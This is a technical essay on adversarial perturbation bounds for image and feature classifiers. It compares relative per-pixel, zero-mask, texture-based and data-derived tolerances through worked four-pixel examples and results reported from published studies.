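Algorithm 3 starts from v = 0. In each iteration, it computes the Jacobian at the current image and looks for the step δv that minimizes ‖v + δv‖∞, subject to the image reaching the target class under the linear approximation. Like the normwise attacks, it does not fix the exact output ŷ. It then adds a fraction α = 0.1 of the step to v, updates the image to x + Dv, and repeats. (The printed pseudocode has x + αDv, which is probably a slip because v already includes the factor α.) Another constraint keeps the pixels between 0 and 1 after the shortened step.

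To minimise a largest entry with software for least-squares problems, Beerens and Higham add one more unknown, u, and require

−u ≤ vᵢ + δvᵢ ≤ u for every pixel i.

The solver minimizes |u|, so u ends up equal to the largest |vᵢ + δvᵢ|. For MNIST, each iteration has 795 unknowns (784 entries of δv, ten outputs and u), ten equations and just over 3,000 inequalities.

After 30 iterations, the attack finishes with the same search over multiples as Algorithms 1 and 2. Multiplying or clipping a change of zero still gives zero, so the background stays unchanged.

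### Why whole strokes turn grey

The perturbations from Algorithm 3 leave the background unchanged, but they are easy to see. Beerens and Higham report large areas where black ink turns grey. (They display the digits as dark ink on white paper, so a loss of brightness in the stored image appears as grey.) This happens because ‖v‖∞ depends only on the largest relative change. Once one pixel has changed by 30 per cent, changing every other pixel by 30 per cent does not increase ‖v‖∞.

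For a linear classifier with two classes, the best solution uses all of this free allowance. The earlier formula, Δxᵢ = −ε fᵢ sign(wᵢ), changes every inked pixel with a non-zero weight by exactly the limit. If one of them changed by less, moving it to the limit would lower the margin further than necessary, so all the changes could then shrink slightly.

With several outputs, a few pixels can change by less than the maximum. In *Democratic Representations*, Studer, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) studied how to solve M linear equations in N unknowns with the smallest possible L∞ norm. They were interested in uses such as radio transmission, where high peaks in a signal require expensive amplifiers. They proved that if the matrix has full rank, some smallest-norm solution has at least N − M + 1 entries at the maximum size. If, in addition, any M columns of the matrix are linearly independent,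 every smallest-norm solution has this property.

Jégou, Furon and Fuchs (2011) use the same effect in *Anti-sparse coding for approximate nearest neighbor search*. They represent a vector by a longer one with the smallest possible L∞ norm, in which most entries are plus or minus the same number, and store only the signs as a compact code. They credit Fuchs with a proof that N − M + 1 entries reach the limit, but Studer and colleagues say he stated the result without a proof or precise conditions.

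For an attack on a digit, N is the number of inked pixels, since the blank ones are already excluded, and M is the number of classes. If a digit has 150 inked pixels and the classifier has ten outputs, at least 141 of those pixels change by the same maximum fraction. This is true even when the attacker can choose ŷ, because the best v overall is also the best v for the ŷ it reaches. If the original class is the only real competitor to the target, there is effectively one constraint, and all 150 pixels can change by the maximum fraction. The exception is a pixel with no influence on the outputs, which has a column of zeros and need not change.

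The theorem doesn't account for the limits on pixel values, which make the grey areas more conspicuous. Pixels in the middle of an MNIST stroke are already close to 1, so those that the perturbation would brighten soon reach the limit. Those that it darkens can lose the full fraction, so the main visible effect is fading.

Repeating the calculation 30 times makes the pattern slightly less exact. Since v + 0.1δv equals 0.9v + 0.1(v + δv), each new v is nine-tenths of the old one plus one-tenth of a new solution. The final perturbation is therefore a weighted average of solutions in which most pixels are at the limit or have run out of room. Pixels that reach the limit in the same direction every time end up with the same relative change, and pixels that switch direction end up with a smaller one.

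Saturation also maximizes the perturbation's 2-norm. If every inked pixel changes by exactly the fraction ε, then ‖Δx‖₂ = ε‖x‖₂, the largest value the relative bound permits. This is why the relative 2-norm and the relative per-pixel ε were both 0.462 in the four-pixel example. Studer and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in radio, where the signal with the lowest peak may need more total power than the signal with the smallest L2 norm.

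### Algorithm 4

Beerens and Higham found that they got less obvious perturbations by replacing the L∞ problem with

min ‖Dv‖₂ subject to ADv = ŷ − y.

Suppose a stroke has 100 pixels of brightness 1, ten with weight 1 and ninety with weight 0.1, and the margin is 5. Fading all 100 pixels by 26 per cent gives the smallest ‖v‖∞, and the L2 length of this change is 2.63. Fading the ten pixels of weight 1 by 46 per cent and the other ninety by less than 5 per cent gives the smallest L2 length, ‖Dv‖₂ = 1.51.

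The uniform fading in this example might look like the mark of a lighter pen. In a real digit, some parts of the stroke have weights of the opposite sign, so Algorithm 3 produces large faded areas next to ink at full strength. Algorithm 4 concentrates on the pixels that influence the classifier most, so its changes can look more like a blotch.

But the new objective also removes the relative bound. Since Δx = Dv, the quantity ‖Dv‖₂ is simply the L2 length of the perturbation, and the problem is the same as

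min ‖Δx‖₂ subject to AΔx = ŷ − y and Δxᵢ = 0 wherever fᵢ = 0.

This is the normwise problem with a zero mask. The size of a positive tolerance no longer matters, because vᵢ can be large enough to produce any Δxᵢ. A pixel of brightness 0.01 may change by as much as a pixel of brightness 0.9, as long as both stay between 0 and 1. Setting every tolerance in the ink to 1 and keeping the others at 0 gives the same solution, apart from small numerical errors in the solver.

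Algorithm 4 in *Adversarial Ink* does not limit relative changes, although it keeps all the constraints of Algorithm 3, including −u ≤ vᵢ + δvᵢ ≤ u, which looks like such a limit. The only difference is that Algorithm 4 minimizes ‖Dv + Dδv‖₂ instead of |u|. Because it does not minimize u and no other constraint limits u from above, the solver can set u = 1,000, and then the inequalities exclude nothing of interest. The preprint and the journal version have the same matrices, so the loss of the relative bound is part of the published method.

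In the four-pixel classifier, only the weights 1 and −1 belong to inked pixels, and their squares add up to 2. The masked L2 solution that removes the margin of 0.6 is therefore Δx = −(0.6/2) × (0, 0, 1, −1) = (0, 0, −0.3, 0.3).

| What the attack minimises | Δx | L2 length | Relative changes in the two inked pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 length, all pixels free (as in Algorithm 2) | (0.12, 0.08, −0.04, 0.04) | 0.155 | 5% and 8% |
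| L2 length, blank pixels fixed (as in Algorithm 4) | (0, 0, −0.3, 0.3) | 0.424 | 37.5% and 60% |
| Largest relative change (as in Algorithm 3) | (0, 0, −0.369, 0.231) | 0.435 | 46% and 46% |

Holding the blank pixels fixed accounts for nearly all of the extra length in this example. Requiring proportional changes as well adds only about 0.01. With many pixels of unequal influence, as in the stroke of 100 pixels, this requirement can add much more.

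### Faint pixels at the edge of a stroke

A zero mask and a relative bound differ most for pixels that are faint but nonzero. MNIST has many of these because its strokes have grey edges. For example, suppose a bright pixel has value 0.9 and a faint one has value 0.05, with weights 1 and −1 and a margin of 0.3. Under the zero mask, the shortest perturbation changes each pixel by 0.15, so the faint one rises to 0.20, four times its original value. The smallest perturbation under the relative bound has ε ≈ 0.32. It lowers the bright pixel by 0.284 and raises the faint one by only 0.016.

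The relative bound therefore protects nearly blank pixels almost as well as blank ones, while the zero mask protects only pixels that are exactly zero. In principle, Algorithm 4 could turn a row of grey edge pixels into solid ink and make the stroke visibly thicker. The relative bound prevents this unless ε is very large.

Beerens and Higham's remark that Algorithm 4 can only take ink away describes its general tendency but isn't strictly true. The constraints let any non-zero pixel rise to 1, and in the four-pixel example one of the two inked pixels gets brighter. The algorithm can't put ink on blank paper, however, and it can't add much in the middle of a stroke. The tendency to remove ink fits the results for 9s, which Algorithm 4 turns into 4s more often than into any other digit. One common way of writing a 4 looks like a 9 without the top of its loop.

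### Which rule makes the images look natural

Algorithm 4 produced the altered 7 at the start of *Adversarial Ink* and the images that Beerens and Higham say could have arisen from slightly uneven ink or pen pressure. The zero mask keeps the background clean, and the L2 objective avoids large grey areas in the ink. Neither effect depends on the relative bound. When Beerens and Higham minimise relative changes, with Algorithm 3, they find the results quite noticeable. So by their own visual judgement, the images support leaving blank pixels alone, but not changing inked pixels in proportion to their brightness.

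A relative bound may still be useful, even though Algorithm 3's images look poor. Algorithm 3 minimizes ε, and at the minimum most pixels have to be at the limit. An attacker could instead choose a somewhat larger ε in advance and look for the shortest perturbation within it. This only requires fixing u in the matrices for Algorithm 4. With a limit of 50 per cent, the four-pixel solution becomes (0, 0, −0.35, 0.25), with relative changes of 44 and 50 per cent and a length of 0.430. There is no solution below about 46 per cent, and the limit has no effect from 60 per cent upwards.

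Such an attack would keep the clean background, restrict the growth of faint edge pixels and still be able to concentrate its changes where they matter. It resembles the L1 attacks with an added L∞ cap that Shirian and colleagues tested, except that this cap would be relative to each pixel's value. Beerens and Higham didn't try it, so their experiments compare only the two extremes of minimising the relative change and not limiting it at all.

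## The case for tolerances set by texture, data or domain rules

The relative per-pixel bound lets bright pixels change more than dark ones, which often suits photographs poorly. With ε = 0.1, a clear sky of brightness 0.9 may vary by 0.09 and dark gravel of brightness 0.1 by 0.01, although specks are easier to spot in the sky. Outside images, the size of a value may be unrelated to how far an attacker can change it. Malware authors can add thousands of padding bytes to a program that had none, but they can't remove a permission that the malicious code needs. Some researchers therefore still set a separate limit for each component, but base it on local texture, the statistics of the data or rules about what an attacker can do.

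### Limits from texture

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, looked for attacks that people can't see and that change few pixels, a count known as the L0 norm. An attack that minimises only this count can give a pixel any colour, so the changed pixels stand out. An L∞ cap limits each change, but a cap small enough to hide changes in clear sky is needlessly small for foliage. Croce and Hein replace the cap with a σ-map, which gives each pixel its own limit according to how much the image varies around it.

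For pixel i and colour channel j, take the pixel's value and those of its left and right neighbours, and let σᵢⱼ⁽ˣ⁾ be the standard deviation of the three numbers. The neighbours above and below give σᵢⱼ⁽ʸ⁾ in the same way. Then

σᵢⱼ = √min(σᵢⱼ⁽ˣ⁾, σᵢⱼ⁽ʸ⁾),

and the attack may change xᵢⱼ to

(1 + λᵢσᵢⱼ) xᵢⱼ, with −κ ≤ λᵢ ≤ κ.

The extreme values allowed for entry xᵢⱼ are (1 ± κσᵢⱼ)xᵢⱼ. This is a componentwise bound with tolerance fᵢⱼ = σᵢⱼxᵢⱼ and κ in place of ε, so the allowed change depends on both the size of the entry and a texture weight σᵢⱼ.

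Taking the minimum prevents changes along horizontal and vertical edges, which Croce and Hein wanted because such changes are easy to see. Along a vertical edge, the colours vary from left to right but not from top to bottom, so σᵢⱼ⁽ʸ⁾ is zero and the pixel can't change. The square root enlarges small values proportionally more than large ones (0.04 becomes 0.2, while 0.25 becomes 0.5). This allows larger changes but still leaves uniform areas untouched.

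The factor xᵢⱼ is meant to preserve colour. The three channels of a pixel share the same λᵢ, so if their σ values are equal, all three change by the same percentage. An orange pixel (0.8, 0.4, 0.1) that gains 20 per cent becomes (0.96, 0.48, 0.12), a brighter orange with the same saturation. Adding 0.16 to each channel would instead give (0.96, 0.56, 0.26), which is paler.

Beerens and Higham multiply by |xᵢ| for a different reason, so that blank paper stays blank. In the colour version of the σ-map, a channel at zero likewise stays at zero, so a black pixel can't change. But greyscale images have no colour to preserve, so Croce and Hein drop the factor and use xᵢ + λᵢσᵢ. A blank pixel can then gain ink if its surroundings vary both horizontally and vertically. The table compares the largest changes the two rules allow in a digit, with κ = 0.8, the value Croce and Hein chose for MNIST.

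| Greyscale pixel | Relative bound, ε = 0.3 | σ-map, κ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Value 1, inside a thick stroke, all neighbours 1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Value 0.5, on the edge of a straight vertical stroke | 0.15 | 0 |
| Value 0, beside a curve, neighbours 0 and 0.8 across, 0 and 0.6 down | 0 | 0.43 |
| Value 0, far from the digit | 0 | 0 |

Both rules keep the background far from the digit clean, but near the digit they are almost opposites. The σ-map prevents the middle of a stroke from fading but lets a curve grow thicker.

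Croce and Hein based two attacks on the σ-map. σ-CornerSearch tries the two extreme values for every pixel separately and ranks these changes by their effect on the classifier's outputs. It then tries random combinations of the top-ranked changes, using more and more pixels until the label changes. σ-PGD is a version of projected gradient descent that always changes k pixels, the maximum allowed. The next table gives the accuracy of two ordinarily trained networks on 500 images under these attacks and under the L0 versions, which don't limit the size of each change.

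| Attack | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (whole test set) | 99.2% | 88.4% |
| L0 CornerSearch (up to 15 / 10 pixels) | 9.2% | 2.2% |
| L0 PGD (up to 15 / 10 pixels) | 3.6% | 7.0% |
| σ-CornerSearch (up to 50 / 100 pixels) | 80.4% | 52.4% |
| σ-PGD (up to 50 / 100 pixels) | 49.2% | 27.6% |

The σ-map makes attacks much harder, even when they change several times as many pixels. σ-PGD fools the networks on roughly 50 per cent of the MNIST digits and 70 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images that they otherwise classify correctly. σ-CornerSearch fools them on only about 20 and 40 per cent, respectively. In a separate test of the smallest L0 attacks on other networks, CornerSearch without the σ-map succeeded on 97 per cent of MNIST images with a median of 7 changed pixels, and on nearly all CIFAR-10 images with a median of 2.

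Croce and Hein compare the σ-map attack with an L0 attack under an L∞ cap only in example images, without success rates. In one photograph, the σ-map and capped attacks each changed 2.7 per cent of the pixels, while the pure L0 attack changed 0.04 per cent. They judged the capped changes clearly visible and the σ-map changes imperceptible. Their case for texture over a uniform cap therefore depends on their own judgement of a small set of images.

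Training against one kind of perturbation also gave only partial robustness to another. Adversarial training with σ-PGD raised MNIST accuracy under that attack from 49.2 to 93.6 per cent, but only from 3.6 to 9.4 per cent under L0 PGD. Training with L∞ attacks gave 88.2 per cent accuracy under σ-PGD, so a uniform limit provided most of the protection on this dataset. These rates are dated, since they come from small networks from 2019.

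### Limits from data and domain rules

Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, study malware, credit applications and spam accounts, where the inputs are lists of features instead of pixels. They replace the usual constraint ‖Δx‖ₚ ≤ ε with

‖ΩΔx‖ₚ ≤ ε,

where Ω is a matrix that the researcher chooses. If Ω is diagonal, it gives each feature a weight, and a feature that changes alone may move by up to ε/Ωᵢᵢ. A large weight therefore means a small tolerance.

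With the L∞ norm, the constraint becomes |Δxᵢ| ≤ ε/Ωᵢᵢ for every i, which is the componentwise bound with fᵢ = 1/Ωᵢᵢ. The relative per-pixel bound is thus the L∞ case with Ω = diag(1/|xᵢ|). This weight is undefined at a blank pixel, where xᵢ = 0. Beerens and Higham's substitution Δx = Dv avoids the problem because D multiplies by |xᵢ| instead of dividing by it.

The same difficulty arises with features that an attacker can't change. Erdemir and colleagues describe their mask as an identity matrix with non-zero diagonal entries only for the changeable features. Taken literally, this gives the other features a weight of zero, which would remove the limit on them instead of fixing them. The training procedure still keeps them fixed, as intended, because it perturbs only the changeable features.

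They also derive Ω from the data in two ways. One gives larger tolerances to more important features, measuring importance by correlation with the label or by Shapley values, which estimate each feature's contribution to a prediction. The other uses the covariance matrix Σ of the data and limits the Mahalanobis distance, √(ΔxᵀΣ⁻¹Δx). Because Σ is generally not diagonal, the limit on one feature depends on how the others change.

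In the credit data, for example, loan amount and duration have a correlation of 0.62. For these two features alone, raising both by one standard deviation gives a Mahalanobis distance of 1.11. Raising the amount by one standard deviation and lowering the duration by one gives 2.29, although both changes have an L2 length of 1.41 in units of standard deviations. The constraint thus favours changes that preserve the usual relationship between the features, which no vector of separate tolerances can do.

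Erdemir and colleagues adversarially trained networks under each constraint, then attacked them by other methods. For Windows malware, the attacks added bytes to real program files without disabling them. A stronger attack on PDF malware could also remove and swap objects. The table shows how often the networks still detected the attacked examples. The covariance column uses Σ from the class the attacker wants to imitate, such as harmless files. Within each row, the training perturbations have about the same average L2 length.

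| Data | Average L2 length in training | Ordinary training | Uniform limit | Covariance | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | 0.1 | 73.0% | 82.7% | 85.4% | 85.3% |
| Windows malware | 25 | 73.0% | 88.4% | 89.0% | 95.8% |
| PDF malware | 1 | 11.1% | 87.4% | 92.9% | – |
| Credit risk | 0.3 | 60.0% | 66.4% | 69.0% | – |
| Credit risk | 1 | 60.0% | 70.6% | 71.0% | – |
| Twitter spam | 0.3 | 17.5% | 58.3% | 67.9% | – |
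| Twitter spam | 0.7 | 17.5% | 89.6% | 89.1% | – |

The mask gives the largest gain on Windows malware, 7.4 percentage points at the larger budget. Erdemir and colleagues acknowledge that this is a best case, because they chose the mask knowing which three groups of features the test attacks affect. The covariance method doesn't need this knowledge, but its advantage on malware is at most a few points. The credit test has only 155 attacked applications, so a gain of 2.6 points is about four applications. For spam, the advantage is nearly ten points at one budget and disappears at another, although Erdemir and colleagues claim that non-uniform training does better at every budget.

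The spam results against DeepFool and the other standard attacks are harder to dismiss, because those attacks don't use Ω and so might be expected to favour uniform training. At a training length of 1, the covariance-trained network detected 89 per cent of DeepFool's examples and the uniformly trained network 53 per cent. The covariance method also did better against the other standard attacks at every budget in that comparison.

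### Limits from the classifier itself

Instead of choosing tolerances and looking for an attack, one can calculate the largest tolerances for which no attack exists. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, do this for a box around an image x. The box contains every point x + f ⊙ v with |vᵢ| ≤ 1, where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. (They write ε for the vector f.)

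Their method calculates upper and lower limits for each layer of the network, enclosing every non-linear unit between two parallel lines. If the lower limit for the correct output is above the upper limits for all the others, no image in the box can change the label. An optimiser then adjusts the n tolerances to maximise the volume, or equivalently to minimise

−(log f₁ + … + log fₙ),

while preserving this guarantee. The logarithm tends to minus infinity as a tolerance approaches zero, so every pixel gets some room. A box that keeps blank pixels fixed has zero volume and would be the worst possible answer.

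For a linear classifier with two classes, the earlier formula rules out any attack within the tolerances as long as |w|·f is less than the margin m. The volume approaches its maximum at

fᵢ = m/(n|wᵢ|).

In the four-pixel picture with weights (−3, −2, 1, −1) and margin 0.6, the best box has tolerances (0.05, 0.075, 0.15, 0.15), while a uniform box allows 0.086 for every pixel. The best box gives the first two pixels, which are blank, less room than the uniform box does because the classifier is more sensitive to them. Their blankness has no effect, since the tolerances would be the same if the two inked pixels were also blank and the margin were unchanged.

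The results for neural networks are similar. For an MNIST network with 300 units in each hidden layer, Liu and colleagues compared the tolerance vectors of all pairs of test images by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with identical proportions. The average was 0.977, and 0.996 after adversarial training, while random non-negative vectors of this length average about 0.75. The pattern of tolerances is therefore nearly the same for every digit, whereas under the relative bound it changes with the position of the strokes, because each pixel's tolerance is proportional to its value.

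Liu and colleagues measure a box's size by the geometric mean of its tolerances, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. For a small MNIST network, the non-uniform box had a mean of 0.0349, which is 1.18 times the uniform box's 0.0295. Adversarial training raised the ratio to 2.4, and across all their networks and datasets it ranged from 1.05 to 5.2. These differences look far larger when expressed as volume, since in 784 dimensions a ratio of 1.05 corresponds to about 10¹⁷ times the volume. A larger box may still exclude perturbations that the uniform box covers, as the four-pixel example shows. The reported sizes are also dated, because they come from small fully connected networks and a 2019 certification method.

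More recent work on training sets larger tolerances for important pixels than for others. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a heat map to find the regions that most influence the classifier's output. During training, attacks may change pixels in these regions by up to 8/255 and all other pixels by up to 7/255. A certificate, by contrast, sets small tolerances for sensitive pixels because the classifier can withstand little change there. In training, the tolerance determines how strong an attack the network learns to resist, so it makes sense to keep attacks at full strength in the most influential regions.

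The effects were modest. With standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images rose from 82.6 to 83.4 per cent, while accuracy under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, barely changed, from 41.6 to 41.7 per cent. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, clean accuracy rose from 91.1 to 93.1 per cent. Some of the gain in clean accuracy may come from training against weaker attacks, since Zhang and colleagues found that a further cut to the smaller budget raised clean accuracy and slightly reduced robustness.

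Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in a preliminary experiment by holding the total budget constant. They divided each image into quarters and allowed changes of up to 6/255 in one quarter and 12/255 in the others. Moving the smaller budget from the bottom right to the top left raised clean accuracy from 76.8 to 78.0 per cent and accuracy under PGD from 46.8 to 47.7 per cent. The distribution of the budget can therefore matter even when the total is fixed, although this comparison involved only two trained networks.

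In *Don't Waste the Noise*, Shirian and Vadaei (2026) set a separate cap on the change at each position in the image and limit the total change to an L1 budget averaging 4/255 per entry. The caps are random numbers centred on 12/255, so they don't depend on texture or importance. Shirian and Vadaei use a map of the classifier's sensitivity to reward changes at positions of above-average sensitivity and penalise changes elsewhere, but the map doesn't alter the caps.

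Across ten adversarially trained models, including large ImageNet networks, this guidance raised the success rate by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points over the best competing attack under the same limits. The guided attack put 19 to 30 per cent of its total change into the most important tenth of positions, compared with about 11 per cent for the competing attacks. A specialised L1 attack was stronger in separate tests. Even so, Shirian and Vadaei show that importance can help an attacker even when it is not part of the definition of a small change.

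### Comparing results when tolerances differ

Someone who can choose f freely can make a classifier look more or less robust. In the four-pixel example, the smallest successful ε is 0.086 if all four tolerances are 1. Setting the tolerances of the two most sensitive pixels to zero raises it to 0.30 for the same classifier and image. *Back in Black* (Mahmood et al., 2021) surveys 20 attacks that don't need access to a network's internals. It argues that success rates from different papers are comparable only if the papers make the same assumptions about the attacker. It puts CornerSearch in a "non-traditional" group because that attack doesn't use the L2 or L∞ norm.

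Setting tolerances still involves choices, which can change the reported results. Croce and Hein use a fixed rule for the σ-map but set κ to 0.8 for MNIST and 0.4 for CIFAR-10. Erdemir and colleagues certified 35 per cent of spam accounts for their uniformly trained network under a uniform limit, and 80 per cent for the same network under a covariance limit. The two percentages refer to regions of different shapes, so the higher one doesn't mean that the network became more robust.

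Supporters of unequal limits can reply that a uniform norm is also a choice of f, with every entry equal to 1, and that its familiarity doesn't make it realistic. They can also still report results on a common scale. Zhang and colleagues train with two budgets but test every network with standard L∞ attacks of size 8/255. Shirian and Vadaei give all the main competing attacks the same caps. Erdemir and colleagues match the average L2 length of the training perturbations. This is a looser control, because two sets with the same average can contain very different changes.

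The reply is strongest where a tolerance comes from a rule that others can check. If a researcher claims that malware needs a certain permission, anyone can remove the permission and see whether the program still works. The nearest equivalent for the square root in the σ-map would be an experiment with human viewers, which Croce and Hein didn't run.

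## What happens to pixels whose value is zero

The relative per-pixel bound doesn't allow any change to a pixel whose stored value is 0. In MNIST such a pixel is blank paper, but in an ordinary scan it is solid black ink, and in a photograph it may be a deep shadow. The bound is equally strict in all three cases because it depends only on the stored value. Unlike a rule about malware permissions, it isn't based on what an attacker can do.

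In a sparse matrix, a zero often means that two parts of the system aren't directly connected, and *Structured Backward Errors of Sparse Generalized Saddle Point Problems* (2025) measures backward error in a way that preserves such zeros. In an image, a zero may reflect a fact about the scene or only the choice of how to number the grey levels.

### The box around an image

Under the relative bound, pixel i may take any value from (1 − ε)xᵢ to (1 + ε)xᵢ, as long as it stays between 0 and 1. Together these intervals form a box around the image. The box has no width for blank pixels, and its other properties follow by simple algebra, although Beerens and Higham don't derive them. With ε = 0.3, pixels have the following room to move:

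| Pixel value | Largest decrease | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 |

Pixels close to zero can barely change, and in a saved file some of them, like zeros, can't change at all. In *THE MNIST DATABASE*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges define each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. A pixel at level k can therefore only change by a whole number of levels no larger than εk. With ε = 0.3, levels 1, 2 and 3 can't change, and level 4 can change by one. With ε = 0.1, the lowest level that can change is 10.

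A larger ε widens the box, but blank pixels still cannot change. At ε = 1, every nonzero pixel can drop to zero, but a pixel of 0.05 can only rise to 0.10 and needs ε = 19 to reach full brightness. If ε has no limit, the only remaining constraint is the zero mask, which keeps blank pixels at zero, as in Algorithm 4.

### When no attack exists

Blank pixels can't contribute to a solution of the attack equation ADv = ŷ − y, and sometimes changing the inked pixels isn't enough to solve it. We can derive exactly when this happens for a linear classifier with two classes. An inked pixel with a positive weight lowers the score most when it changes to 0, which contributes wᵢxᵢ. One with a negative weight lowers it most when it changes to 1, which contributes |wᵢ|(1 − xᵢ). If these contributions sum to less than the margin, no relative attack succeeds at any ε, and neither does an attack with a zero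 mask.

In the four-pixel picture x = (0, 0, 0.8, 0.5), with weights (−3, −2, 1, −1), a relative attack can change only the two nonzero pixels, which can lower the score by at most 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. The margin is 0.6, so a relative attack can succeed. If the offset were 1.1 instead of 0.3, the margin would be 1.4 and no relative attack could succeed. An L2 perturbation of length 0.36 would still reach the boundary, mainly by raising the two zero pixels.

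The smallest relative ε for such an image is infinite, and one such image makes the average over a dataset infinite. The median stays finite if most images have a finite ε, but it doesn't show whether the classifier withstands attacks on the other images or the measure rules out the attacks that would work.

Real digits usually have enough nonzero pixels to satisfy the linear equations. In *Inverted MNIST Digit Data*, a forum thread started by gus s, Martijn Froeling counted 608 zeros in one MNIST training image, which leaves 176 nonzero pixels for ten equations. A solution therefore nearly always exists if these pixels may take any value, but the limits at 0 and 1 could make an attack impossible.

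For an image that is entirely zero, the box is a single point and no relative attack exists. The relative 2-norm is undefined, because it divides by ‖x‖₂ = 0. The normwise attacks in *Adversarial Ink* would also fail, since their final search only covers perturbations up to the length of the image, which is zero. An attack with an absolute L2 or L∞ bound can still perturb the image. This matters for a program that checks whether a form field is empty, because a blank field is one of its most important inputs, and under a relative measure it counts as perfectly robust whatever the program does.

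### Ink at full strength

A pixel at 1 can only get fainter, so an attack that has to brighten it can't use it, just as it can't use a blank pixel. The extreme case is a bilevel image, where every pixel is either 0 or 1, so ink can fade but never spread. If the file has to stay bilevel, the only possible change is to erase whole pixels, which requires ε = 1.

MNIST images also have grey pixels. LeCun and colleagues explain that the original scans contained only black and white pixels, and that the greys come from anti-aliasing, which smoothed the edges when a program resized each digit. In the image whose pixels Froeling counted, only two have the maximum value. The other 174 inked pixels can get brighter, though a pixel at 0.99 can gain only 0.01.

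Beerens and Higham say that Algorithm 4 "may only take away ink". This is strictly true only of saturated pixels, but they use it to explain which wrong digits are easiest to reach. For each of 1,000 images, they recorded the wrong class that needed the smallest perturbation. The table shows how often a given class was easiest to reach from images of a given digit, under Algorithm 2, which can change the background, and Algorithm 4, which can't.

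| Change | Algorithm 2 | Algorithm 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 7 | 4% | 10% |
| 9 to 4 | 23% | 63% |
| 4 to 9 | 64% | 36% |
| 6 to 5 | 52% | 39% |
| 5 to 8 | 13% | 26% |
| 4 to 8 | 10% | 25% |

The first three rows fit the explanation, since turning a 3 into a 7 or a 9 into a 4 mostly means removing ink, and turning a 4 into a 9 means adding some. The other rows don't. Removing part of a 6's loop can make it a 5, but this change is less common under Algorithm 4. A person would have to add strokes to turn a 5 or a 4 into an 8, but those changes are about twice as common. The network probably doesn't recognize digits by their strokes as a person does, so fading some ink that counts against an 8 can be enough to change the classification. The 3-to-7 result is also weak evidence, because the 1,000 images include only about 100 of each digit and the difference is about six images.

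### The same picture stored the other way round

The numbers in MNIST measure the amount of ink, but most image files use the opposite convention, storing black as 0 and white as 255. Idiap's *Images are returned in wrong format (black and white exchanged)*, a bug report about an MNIST software package, describes this mismatch.

In TIFF, a widely used format for scans, a field in the file records whether 0 means white or black (*TIFF 6.0 Specification*, 1992). The same greyscale page can therefore be stored with zeros for the paper or for the ink. For fax-type compression, the specification "somewhat arbitrarily" makes white-is-zero the normal choice.

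The effect on the relative bound is large. Store the four-pixel picture as z = 1 − x = (1, 1, 0.2, 0.5), and let the classifier convert z back to x before computing the score, so that it gives every picture the same label as before. In terms of z the weights are (3, 2, −1, 1), and the margin is still 0.6. The smallest relative change is now

ε = 0.6 / (3 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.6 / 5.7 ≈ 0.105,

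compared with 0.462 before. The two blank pixels now produce 88 per cent of the drop in the score.

A third option is to store x − 0.5, which puts zero at mid-grey. The next table compares the three versions. All changes are in units of ink, so a positive number means a darker mark.

| Stored as | Smallest relative ε | Change in ink | L2 length of this change | Smallest possible L2 change | The same, as a relative 2-norm |
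|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.462 | (0, 0, −0.369, 0.231) | 0.435 | 0.155 | 0.164 |
| x − 0.5 | 0.214 | (0.107, 0.107, −0.064, 0) | 0.165 | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| 1 − x | 0.105 | (0.105, 0.105, −0.021, 0.053) | 0.159 | 0.155 | 0.102 |

The smallest L2 change is the same in every row, and so is the smallest L∞ change, 0.086. The relative 2-norm depends on the storage convention because ‖x‖₂ and ‖1 − x‖₂ differ. It varies by a factor of two here, and the relative per-pixel ε varies by a factor of more than four.

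These results are derivations from the earlier formulas, and they have a simple general form. If a file stores (x − μ)/σ instead of x, the relative bound on the stored values is the same as

|Δxᵢ| ≤ ε|xᵢ − μ|.

The scale σ cancels, but the zero point μ remains. Percentages of a temperature also depend on the zero point. Ten per cent of 20 °C is 2 degrees, but ten per cent of the same temperature in kelvin, 293 K, is 29 degrees. Percentages make sense for quantities with a natural zero, such as length or the amount of ink. The natural zero of a pixel's brightness is the absence of light, but in a scanned document the pixels with that value are the ink.

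The encoding convention can even reverse a comparison between two classifiers. A second classifier with weights (−1, −1, 2, −2) and no offset also has a margin of 0.6 on the four-pixel picture. For x, the smallest relative ε is 0.462 for the original classifier and 0.231 for the second, so the original looks twice as robust. For 1 − x, the values are 0.105 and 0.176, so the original looks less robust. In L2, the second classifier is more robust in both encodings.

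For real networks, the comparison needs the conversion step from the four-pixel example, because training a new network on the inverted images would also change the classifier. gus s trained a small network briefly on both versions of MNIST and got 91.8 per cent accuracy with the background at 1 and 96.4 per cent with it at 0. Froeling nearly eliminated a similar gap by adding a layer that normalises the inputs. If two such networks differ in their smallest ε, part of the difference may come from training.

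### Mean subtraction

Many networks take inputs in which zero is neither black nor white. Albumentations' *Input Normalization* (2025), a guide from the makers of an image-processing library, says that modern models first divide pixel values by 255, then subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation. The usual means for red, green and blue are 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406. The YOLO object detectors subtract nothing, so zero is still black. One of the three modes in TensorFlow's *preprocess input* scales pixels to between −1 and 1, which makes zero mid-grey.

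Applying the relative bound after subtracting 0.485 from the red channel gives odd results. A red value of 0.485 can't change at all, while black can change by 0.485ε and white by 0.515ε. Black and white therefore have almost the same tolerance, and values near the middle of the range have the least.

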